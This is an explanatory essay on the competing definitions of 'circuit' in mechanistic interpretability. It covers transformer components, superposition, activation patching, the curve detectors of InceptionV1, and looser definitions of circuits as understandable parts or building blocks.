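# What "circuit" means in language model interpretability

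## The parts of a transformer that the definitions refer to

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. In this field, a "circuit" is a part of a network that does some identifiable piece of its computation, but researchers agree on little beyond that. Some use the word for a pair of matrices, and others for a diagram of a model's activity on a single sentence. Neel Nanda calls it a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Most of the language models these researchers study are transformers, and each definition, applied to a language model, refers to some arrangement of a transformer's parts.

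### From token to prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This section uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Rome", and follows the last token, "of".

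The model first looks up the vector for "of" in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and can be tens of thousands of numbers long in a large one. At this point it contains no information about the Colosseum.

From here on the model adds. Each layer takes the current vector $x_l$ at a position, computes another vector of the same length from it, and adds that to what was there:

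$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head working at "of" can read the streams only at that position and earlier ones. It gives each of those positions a weight, combines information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at "of". It does this using four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. Only attention moves information between positions, so a model that predicts "Rome" here must have used at least one head to bring in information about the Colosseum.

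Researchers can treat a single head as a separate part because each head in a layer adds to the stream independently. This is harder to see in textbook descriptions, which stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues divide that matrix into one block per head and show that the outcome is the same if each head multiplies its result by its own block and adds the product to the stream.

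The other kind of layer is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; some papers say "feed-forward network"). It works on each position by itself. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function $g$ to each number separately, then multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The values just after the non-linear function are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result as a sum over neurons:

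$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron $u$ has a fixed input vector, which acts as a pattern detector, and a fixed output vector. Roughly speaking, the more closely the stream matches the input vector, the more of the output vector the layer adds to the stream.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at "of" into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The same thing happens at every position, so the model also predicts what follows "Colosseum". To produce longer text, the program running the model appends the chosen token and repeats the process.

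A transformer with no layers multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, so it can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". A full-size transformer still contains this direct path, as one term of the sum.

### Weights and activations

The numbers in all these matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular prompt, including the vectors in the stream, the neuron values, and the proportions in which a head draws on earlier positions. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" in the prompt changes the activations.

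Some definitions of "circuit" refer to weights and others to activations, and the two kinds support different claims. A connection in the weights exists for every input but may have no effect on most of them. A pattern of activations shows what the model did on certain prompts, but the model may do something else on other prompts.

Weights can be informative even without a prompt. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, one can multiply an early layer's output weights by a much later layer's input weights. Elhage and colleagues call the product "virtual weights". It describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer picks up, however many layers lie between them.

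### Features, directions and superposition

A number inside a model has no obvious meaning on its own, so researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the property that a text is Python code. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three ways to make it more precise. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that includes arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second requires that humans understand the property, which would exclude anything a model has discovered and people have not. The third, which the paper prefers, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though the paper concedes that this is slightly circular. The difficulty of defining a feature also affects every definition of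 "circuit" that starts from features.

The usual hypothesis is that a model stores a feature as a direction. A list of *n* numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. In word embeddings, for example, if you subtract the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and add the arrow for "woman", the result is near the arrow for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. On this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. A good deal of evidence supports this hypothesis, but it may not hold for every feature.

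Large language models seem rarely to have one neuron for each feature, though that would be the most convenient case. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes an imaginary model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. An observer who saw one of these neurons fire could not tell which of its two features was present.

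One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. At most *n* arrows can be at right angles to one another in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

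Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at about 0.31 of full strength. The network can tolerate this if features seldom occur together. The toy-model work leaves open whether large models also use superposition, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* interprets its results as evidence that they do, at least in early layers.

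Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so it is a mistake to use the two terms as synonyms, as people sometimes do. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also points this out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so they are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has no more features than dimensions. With or without superposition, a circuit whose parts are polysemantic neurons would mix unrelated features, which is one reason later work looks for substitutes for neurons.

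### Why the residual stream has no privileged basis

A basis is a choice of axes for a space. The neurons in an MLP layer form a basis that researchers call privileged, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

The residual stream has no such axes. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. Rotating all the vectors in the stream and adjusting those matrices to compensate would change the model's internal values but not its outputs. So there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything in particular, and researchers cannot find the stream's features by examining its coordinates one by one.

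Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced its normalisation step (which rescales the stream before each layer) with a version that rotation does not affect. Random rotations then changed the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by less than the choice of random seed does, which supports the argument from the architecture. However, in a typical layer of the trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary.

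They suspected the training algorithm, Adam, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate, but could not prove it. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. This evidence comes from one very small model, though it fits the earlier result. "No privileged basis" is best read as a statement about the architecture, since ordinary training produces models that slightly violate it.

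### From a sum to a graph

The vector that any component reads is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. One can therefore list the contributions separately and draw them. Each component becomes a node, each contribution from one component to another becomes an edge, and the drawing is a computational graph. A model with one attention head followed by one MLP layer has four nodes, counting the embedding and the logits, and six edges:

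- from the embedding to the head, to the MLP layer and to the logits
- from the head to the MLP layer and to the logits
- from the MLP layer to the logits

The final prediction can be split in the same way. If the scale of the last normalisation step is held fixed, the logit for "Rome" is a sum with one term per component, and multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its term.

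A model has more than one such graph. The nodes can be whole layers, heads or single neurons, and a head can count as one node or as a separate node at each token position. Two people studying the same model can therefore mean different things by "a subgraph".

Some recent models also depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers, with coefficients that depend partly on the input. Kimi (2026) says its model Kimi K3 retrieves earlier representations selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly". According to the formula in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer in this design receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. One can still draw a graph for such models, but the strength of its edges changes with the prompt.

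Updates to the residual stream are additive, but the model as a whole is not. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, describes what happens if someone adds a vector *v* to the stream at some layer. Ten layers later, the stream is not simply its old value plus *v*, because each layer in between has received a changed input and responded to it non-linearly. I think this limits what a graph can establish. The graph correctly records which outputs went into which inputs, but it does not predict the effect of removing one of those outputs, which someone can only learn by removing it and running the model.

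### Ablation and activation patching

Removing a component in this sense is called ablation. The researcher runs the model, replaces one internal value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and looks at the output. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. Both zero and the average can push later layers into a state they would not encounter on real text.

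Both methods are imprecise. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" conveys that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, and that a location comes next. If ablating a component makes the answer worse, the component could have been handling any of these facts.

Activation patching narrows this down by taking the replacement from a carefully matched prompt. In the example that Heimersheim and Nanda use, the researcher

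1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved one;
3. checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every other MLP layer.

Patching only traces the difference between the two prompts. These prompts share their language and grammar, so a component that handles only those should have much the same value in both runs, and patching it should have little effect. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would instead locate where the model represents the language.

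In a successful patch, Lincroft and colleagues copy the state of the stream at layer 20 from the token "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". But decoding that same state directly with the unembedding matrix ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so decoding an activation is not the same experiment as testing its effect.

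The direction of a patch also matters. The prompt that produces the behaviour of interest is called clean, and the other is called corrupted. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. If the behaviour requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone does not break it.

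Patching is also possible in models without a single plain stream: *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts both patching and ablation to several parallel ones.

### The senses of "circuit"

With these parts in hand, the main uses of the word are as follows.

- A feature-and-weight circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them.
- In the loose sense, a circuit is any part of a model that performs a computation a person can understand.
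- The QK circuit and the OV circuit are two matrices that belong to a single attention head: the first determines where the head attends, the second what it writes once it attends.
- A task subgraph is a subset of a model's computational graph that, researchers claim, is sufficient for a chosen behaviour.
- A feature circuit is a directed graph of learned features, units found by training a second, sparse model on the first, that are causally responsible for an output.
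- An attribution graph is a feature circuit for one prompt, computed in a replacement model that approximates the original.
- A circuit of learned weight components consists of pieces into which researchers have decomposed the weights rather than the activations.

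## Circuits as features joined by weights

The definition of a circuit as features joined by weights comes from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. They often studied circuits with fewer than a dozen features, but the definition sets no limit on size.

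A glossary at the end of the essay is more exact. The nodes of a circuit are neurons or directions, where a direction is a linear combination of the neurons in one layer. Two nodes have an edge between them if they are in adjacent layers. When both nodes are neurons, the weight of the edge is simply the weight between those neurons. When they are directions, it is

$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. The row vectors $n_1$ and $n_2$ list how much of each neuron goes into each direction. Suppose both layers have two neurons, and

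$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad n_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8), \quad n_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Then $n_1 W$ is $(2.0,\ 1.8)$, and the weight of the edge is $2.0 \times 0.6 + 1.8 \times 0.8 = 2.64$. This weight is how much one unit of activity along $n_1$ changes the later layer's input along $n_2$. If both vectors represent single neurons, the edge weight is one entry of $W$, so neurons are a special case of directions. The later layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so if $n_2$ mixes several neurons, the edge weight does not determine the layer's output.

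### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The group's most thorough example is a family of ten neurons that respond to curves, in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that each neuron responds most to curves in one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Together, the ten neurons cover most orientations.

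InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies each neuron at every position in the image. The weight between two neurons is therefore a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position. For the curve detectors the grid is 5 × 5. If $x_i(p)$ is the activation of earlier neuron $i$ at position $p$, the input to curve detector $j$ is

$$a_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_{ij}(\delta)\, x_i(p + \delta)$$

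where $\delta$ runs over the 25 offsets and $b_j$ is a constant. A function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero.

Most of the input to a full curve detector comes from two kinds of neuron in the previous layer, 3a: line detectors and simpler, early curve detectors. Olah and colleagues show the grid of weights that connects one early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the full detector responds to, and the surrounding weights are zero or slightly negative. For an early detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

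These weights can be read as an algorithm. At each point along a possible arc, a short piece of curve detected in the right orientation raises the later neuron's input, and a piece that bends the opposite way lowers it. A real curve raises the input at many points at once. The early detectors in 3a also respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, an effect that *Curve Detectors* calls an echo. The detectors in 3b have no echoes, and the negative weights would help explain why. A curve that causes an echo in one early detector also strongly excites the opposing one, which lowers the later neuron's input.

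The grids for the other orientations look like rotated copies of the same pattern, a property called equivariance. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) trace the circuit back to the start of the network, through lines and early curves to Gabor filters, simple detectors of edges and stripes. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but equivariance reduces the amount a person has to understand by a factor of around 50, because so many neurons are rotated versions of one another.

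Many neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, receive their input through an intermediate step that compresses the previous layer into fewer channels. For the published grids, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together, a simplification that they acknowledge ignores a ReLU in between. So even in the standard example, an edge is a product of weights rather than a weight stored in the model.

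### Evidence that the reading is right

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what it connects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divides reverse engineering into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights between them. The first layer of an image network is an exception because its inputs are pixels, so its weights can be viewed as small pictures.

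For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments. Four concern only what the neurons respond to:

- Images that researchers optimise to excite a neuron as much as possible turn out to contain curves.
- So do the photographs that excite it most.
- Artificial drawings of curves excite it at the expected orientations, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
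- If someone rotates a photograph, one detector stops firing as the next one starts.

The remaining arguments use the circuit. The incoming weights amount to an algorithm for detecting curves, the neurons that read from curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals, and a copy of the circuit with handwritten weights behaves in much the same way. These arguments are partly circular, because they explain the weights by what the neurons mean and then use the weights to support that meaning. The evidence from images avoids this problem because it does not depend on the weights.

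That evidence is strong but imperfect. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Images with curves or imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's expected activation, which weights each activation level by its size and frequency. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause misfires. A closer look at what had excited the neuron often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The best artificial curves pushed detectors as far as 24 standard deviations above their average. The detectors are fragile, though, because barely visible changes to a drawing could also move their response by several standard deviations.

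The handwritten copy is the most demanding of the tests. Olah describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to curve detectors. In this clean-room reimplementation, the weights came from the researchers' account of the algorithm, not from the trained network. *Curve Circuits* reports that, on artificial curves, the handwritten detectors approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, though they handle colour and texture less well. Neel Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, adds that the researchers inserted the handwritten neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance.

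The working copy is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, since a misreading of the weights would be unlikely to produce one. It is weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else with the same weights, because the copy leaves out whatever the researchers had not understood.

### What the definition requires

Because the edges are weights, they are the same for every input, and a researcher can inspect the curve circuit without showing the network any images. To explain why a particular photograph activated a curve detector, *Curve Detectors* multiplies each weight by the earlier neuron's activation on that photograph. This check was useful because many of the images that most activated one detector were of clocks, and the calculation traced the response to the curves in them. The result describes only one image, whereas the circuit, as *Zoom In* uses the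 term, is the set of weights used in the calculation.

A circuit also doesn't have to reach the model's output. The curve circuit ends at the curve detectors, in an early layer, and someone could understand it completely without knowing how InceptionV1 classifies a picture as a clock. Another circuit, closer to the output, spans four layers and has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other, then converge on neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah reports that when researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. That result makes the account of the circuit more convincing, but the four layers would meet the definition of a circuit without it.

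A circuit also doesn't have to account for any particular share of the model's behaviour, or even of a single neuron's input. Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections to the curve detectors and many small weights whose role they do not understand. At the time of Olah's talk, the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They judge understanding locally, by whether a person can predict what will change if someone edits the circuit's weights. They accept that statements about circuits cover much less than statements about the whole model, and hope that statements about the whole model will eventually break down into statements about circuits.

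The glossary does not require a circuit to be understandable. It defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, and separately defines a "meaningful" feature as one that responds to a property someone can put into words. Taken literally, the definition of a circuit covers any two neurons in adjacent layers, even if the weight between them is close to zero. Elsewhere in the essay, Olah and colleagues refer to "tightly linked" features, but they give no threshold. I would therefore separate the definition, which describes a structure, from the discovery that people can understand some of these structures.

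### The three claims and the debt to biology

*Zoom In* presents that discovery as part of a set of three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This claim is known as universality.

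Olah and colleagues call the claims speculative and mean them partly as advice on how to study networks. They cite as a precedent Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The evidence for universality was thin, and Olah and colleagues call it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between blurred and finely detailed areas, in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Universality also covers circuits, and showing that would require identifying the same features across several layers of several models and finding the same structure in the weights between them. Correlated activity would not be enough to identify the same feature, since detectors for different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would often fire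 together. If universality were false, circuits would still exist, but researchers would have to start over with each model and would probably concentrate on a few important ones.

The group took much of its method from neuroscience, including artificial stimuli and tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus varies. Both are standard tools for studying vision in animals. The term "circuit motif", for a pattern such as equivariance that recurs across circuits, comes from systems biology. *Curve Detectors* points out that researchers studying an artificial network, unlike neuroscientists, can read and change every weight.

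### Polysemantic neurons

The definition works best when each neuron has one meaning, but one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the edge stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. The edge still has a definite weight and the two neurons still form a circuit, but a reader can no longer tell from the weight which meaning affects which.

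In principle, a direction can represent a feature that has no neuron of its own. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A direction that combines those neurons in the right proportions could serve as the "car" node, and $n_1 W n_2^T$ would give its edges. The glossary does not explain how to find the direction.

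Another approach keeps the polysemantic neuron and divides the weights that lead to it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) does this for a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, removing weights that matter little for its response to one kind of image. Pruning for each kind of image yielded separable subcircuits. As a control, the researchers split the same images at random into two halves, and the resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily. This suggests that the unit's two meanings depend on different weights. However, each subcircuit depends on a chosen set of images, so this approach loses one advantage of defining circuits by weights.

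Even the curve detectors, the cleanest family in the network, were an incomplete set of nodes. There were gaps between their preferred orientations, and some "double curve" neurons responded to two orientations at once. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as combinations of learned features. She found curve features that filled several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. That remaining feature shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser, which suggests it was partly an artifact of the method. She describes the work as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey.

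*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) casts doubt on whether single directions are the right nodes. Its method groups directions into blocks and lets each feature occupy a whole block. One block responded to curves of every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the curve in a test image turned through a full circle. Three periodic patterns accounted for 89% of its variance. One of them repeats every 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to opposite orientations. Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of one continuous structure.

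If they are right, the weights of the curve circuit stay the same, but the graph changes. Ten nodes become one, and an edge between two blocks is a matrix instead of a number. This depends on their hypothesis that activations are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes. Still, the same trained network has at least three plausible sets of nodes for curves, and *Zoom In* gives no rule for choosing among them.

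### Applying the definition to a transformer

InceptionV1, as Nanda notes, has no attention heads and no residual stream. Both make the definition harder to apply.

The choice of nodes is less obvious. Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, and the residual stream has no privileged basis to choose directions from. An attention head outputs a vector, so it is neither a neuron nor a direction, and a feature in the glossary's sense has only a single value.

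The rule that edges join adjacent layers also fails, because the residual stream connects layers that are far apart. For two MLP neurons at the same token position, the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues describe offer a repair. The edge from an earlier neuron $u$ to a later neuron $v$ is the product of $u$'s output vector and $v$'s input vector:

$$w^{\text{out}}_u \cdot w^{\text{in}}_v$$

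This covers only the direct path, leaving out the rescaling before each layer and anything the layers in between do with the earlier neuron's output. A residual stream therefore complicates the analysis but does not prevent it. ResNetV2-50, one of the networks in which Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors, also has a residual stream.

Attention is a deeper problem. In InceptionV1, the weight between neurons at two positions depends only on how far apart the positions are, and it is fixed after training. In a transformer, training fixes an attention head's matrices, but how much the head passes from one token to another changes with the prompt, so a feature at one token has no fixed weight to a feature at another.

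## Loose definitions: an understandable part, a building block

A looser use of "circuit" avoids this problem because it does not depend on fixed weights between features. Nanda calls the term fuzzy but gives a working definition of a circuit as "the sub part of a model that does some understandable computation", which produces interpretable features from earlier interpretable features. He offers this as an intuition, and each part of it leaves something unspecified.

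### Nanda's definition, clause by clause

A "sub part" could be of any size and consist of neurons, attention heads, whole MLP layers or a few rows of a matrix. The preceding sentence in the glossary is more specific, defining a circuit as the subset of a model's weights and non-linearities that maps some earlier features to some later ones. Because this definition includes non-linearities, a circuit can contain attention heads, which use one (the softmax function) to set how much information they take from each position.

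That more specific sentence also leaves out "understandable". So a part of a model that turns features into features in a way nobody can follow is a circuit by that definition but not by the glossary's other one.

A circuit's input and output features must both be interpretable, but Nanda thinks it is unclear whether a feature can be uninterpretable. He gives the edge case of image models, which can use patterns that humans cannot detect to classify pictures, including pictures from outside the training set. Suppose part of a network computes such a pattern from edges and textures. A person might follow every step of the arithmetic, but the part would count as a circuit only if the pattern counts as interpretable, which Nanda leaves undecided.

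He is less strict about the steps between the two ends. Ideally they represent interpretable features too, but "this is not essential". This makes it harder to say what an understandable computation is. In one of his examples, the model looks up a fact: it represents that a token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower", and from this it produces the feature "is in Paris". If hundreds of neurons contribute to the lookup and none of them has a recognisable meaning, a person can state what the part computes but not how. I think the definition has to include this case, or the remark about intermediate steps would have little point. But describing the result of a computation is a much weaker kind of understanding than reverse-engineering it.

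### End-to-end circuits

Nanda calls a circuit end-to-end if it runs from the model's input to its output. Such a circuit starts and ends with tokens, which he says people can "hopefully" understand without further analysis, so it almost automatically meets the requirement that features be interpretable. For a circuit in the middle of a model, researchers first have to establish what the features at each end mean, as Olah and colleagues did for the curve detectors.

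Two of the three circuits he lists as well understood are end-to-end:

- The induction circuit consists of two attention heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence. It starts from tokens and ends by raising the score of a token.
- The indirect object identification circuit completes a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives something to someone. It raises the score of "Mary" above that of "John".

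The third, the curve circuit, is not end-to-end, because it stops at the curve detectors.

A circuit can be end-to-end and still explain only why the model scores one possible output above another. In the task with John and Mary, Nanda notes, researchers ask why the model scores one name above the other, not why it prefers either name to a word like "the".

### Features, circuits and motifs as building blocks

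Other writers describe circuits loosely by calling something the building block of a network, but they disagree about what the block is. Nanda says it is the feature. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), gives line detectors and curve detectors as examples of "simple building blocks" from which a network can build detectors for complex objects. Line and curve detectors are neurons that represent features, but a curve detector is also the end point of the curve circuit, so the blocks could equally be called small circuits.

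*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls features the building blocks of a network's internal representations and circuits the "primary building block" of networks. It cites Olah and colleagues for the second statement, although *Zoom In* calls features the fundamental unit. The two uses of "building block" are compatible if features are units of representation and circuits are units of computation, as the paper's formal definitions suggest. It defines a feature as a unit of representation that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors, and a circuit as a subgraph of features and the weights that connect them. A circuit in this sense contains smaller pieces, and often smaller circuits, so if "building block" means a smallest piece, it suits features better.

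Bereska and Gavves also hope that motifs will shed light on the "fundamental building blocks" underlying the intelligence of neural networks. They define a motif as a repeated pattern of features or circuits that emerges across models and tasks. Their examples include curve detectors, induction circuits and branch specialisation (the tendency of related neurons to gather in the same branch of a divided layer), though the last is neither a feature nor a circuit. Nanda defines a motif even more loosely, as some abstract notion that recurs between features or circuits in different models or contexts. His examples include equivariance, induction heads, and the way heads combine to form induction heads.

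I find it simplest to treat a motif as a pattern and a circuit as one instance of it. The induction circuit in a given model consists of particular heads, which a researcher can ablate. The motif is the pattern this circuit shares with induction circuits in other models.

How much they have in common is uncertain. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong form of universality, in which the same core circuits arise in all models with similar training, from a weak form, in which models converge on analogous solutions but may implement them with different circuits. They report evidence for the weak form but not for the strong one. If that is right, models that share a motif may use the same method without using the same circuit.

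Ordinary building blocks are also reusable and stackable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) comes closest to requiring this of circuits, which it describes as chains of operations that turn input features into output features. Both motifs and circuits are supposed to be reusable, so that manipulating one has systematic effects across many inputs. They would also combine, because the goal is to decompose an entire network into "a hierarchy of understandable features and circuits".

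*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) observes that researchers, whether they search for circuits by hand or automatically, mostly study individual circuits and give less thought to how subcircuits relate and compose. If two related tasks share components, the usual methods do not favour explanations that reflect this. The 2023 survey notes that each part of a digital circuit has a fixed function, whereas a large network can often keep working after someone removes whole layers.

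Some surveys also define circuits both as building blocks and by task, which makes it less clear that circuits can be combined. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes circuits as "features linked by weights" and then as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a given task. The curve circuit fits the first description, but it fits the second only if detecting curves counts as a task. If two circuits are each minimal for their own task, the circuit formed by joining them may not be minimal for any task.

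### Hard cases

A single attention head can meet Nanda's definition. Some heads lower the score of whatever token they attend to, which researchers call copy suppression. A person can state this rule, and both the token and its score are interpretable. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts research on single components as circuit research. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers treated individual heads as circuits.

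In a graph whose nodes are heads, however, a single head is one node with no edges. It fits Bereska and Gavves's definition only if one looks inside the head and treats its matrices as the weights between features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph with nodes and edges, but one of its two examples is "QK circuits", a term that usually refers to something inside a single head.

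**The whole model.** Every graph is a subgraph of itself, so an entire network satisfies the definition in Bereska and Gavves. Other researchers rule this out by limiting the circuit's size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, requires a "sparse subgraph" that is responsible for a given behaviour. Nanda sets no size limit, apart from whatever "sub part" implies. Under his definition, a large language model isn't a circuit because nobody can understand its computation as a whole. A tiny model trained only to add numbers might be one, and I see no harm in calling it that.

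Rai and colleagues divide the study of a behaviour into finding the components responsible for it (localisation) and working out what each one does (interpretation). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) makes a similar division and uses "circuit discovery" only for the search for components. In this usage, the components count as a circuit once researchers have found them, even if nobody yet understands what any of them does.

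*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly describes circuits as subgraphs that "implement specific algorithmic functions". By this description, a circuit must implement an algorithm, but nobody has to know what the algorithm is.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "circuit" in two senses. The first is as another name for an understandable computational graph. The second comes from a method called circuit probing, in which an optimiser searches for the sparsest subnetwork sufficient to compute a variable the researcher has guessed. The review calls this subnetwork a circuit even though nobody has to understand how it computes the variable.

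Nanda's definition is hard to apply to this case because he wrote "understandable", not "understood". The part may well qualify, but researchers cannot be sure until one of them understands it.

Suppose someone studies a set of weights for a year without changing them and can then predict what any edit would do, but cannot explain the mechanism to colleagues. *Zoom In* judges understanding by predictions of this kind, and the colleagues can check them without understanding the mechanism themselves. That seems enough to call the weights an understandable part. If the researcher had only a strong feeling of understanding after studying the same weights, the colleagues would have nothing to check.

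### Whether "understandable" describes the model or the observer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. This view is partly right, since ten curve detectors that are rotated copies of one another are simpler than ten unrelated neurons, whoever looks at them. But whether something is understandable also depends on who is trying to understand it, just as the legibility of handwriting depends on both the writing and the reader.

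Researchers have measured interpretability by recording an observer's judgement. In one study that Rai and colleagues describe, people marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In another, people rated their confidence in an interpretation from 0 to 3. The observer need not be human, since researchers have also used language models to write and score explanations. Rai and colleagues distinguish these judgements from faithfulness, which for a feature means that it really exists in the model.

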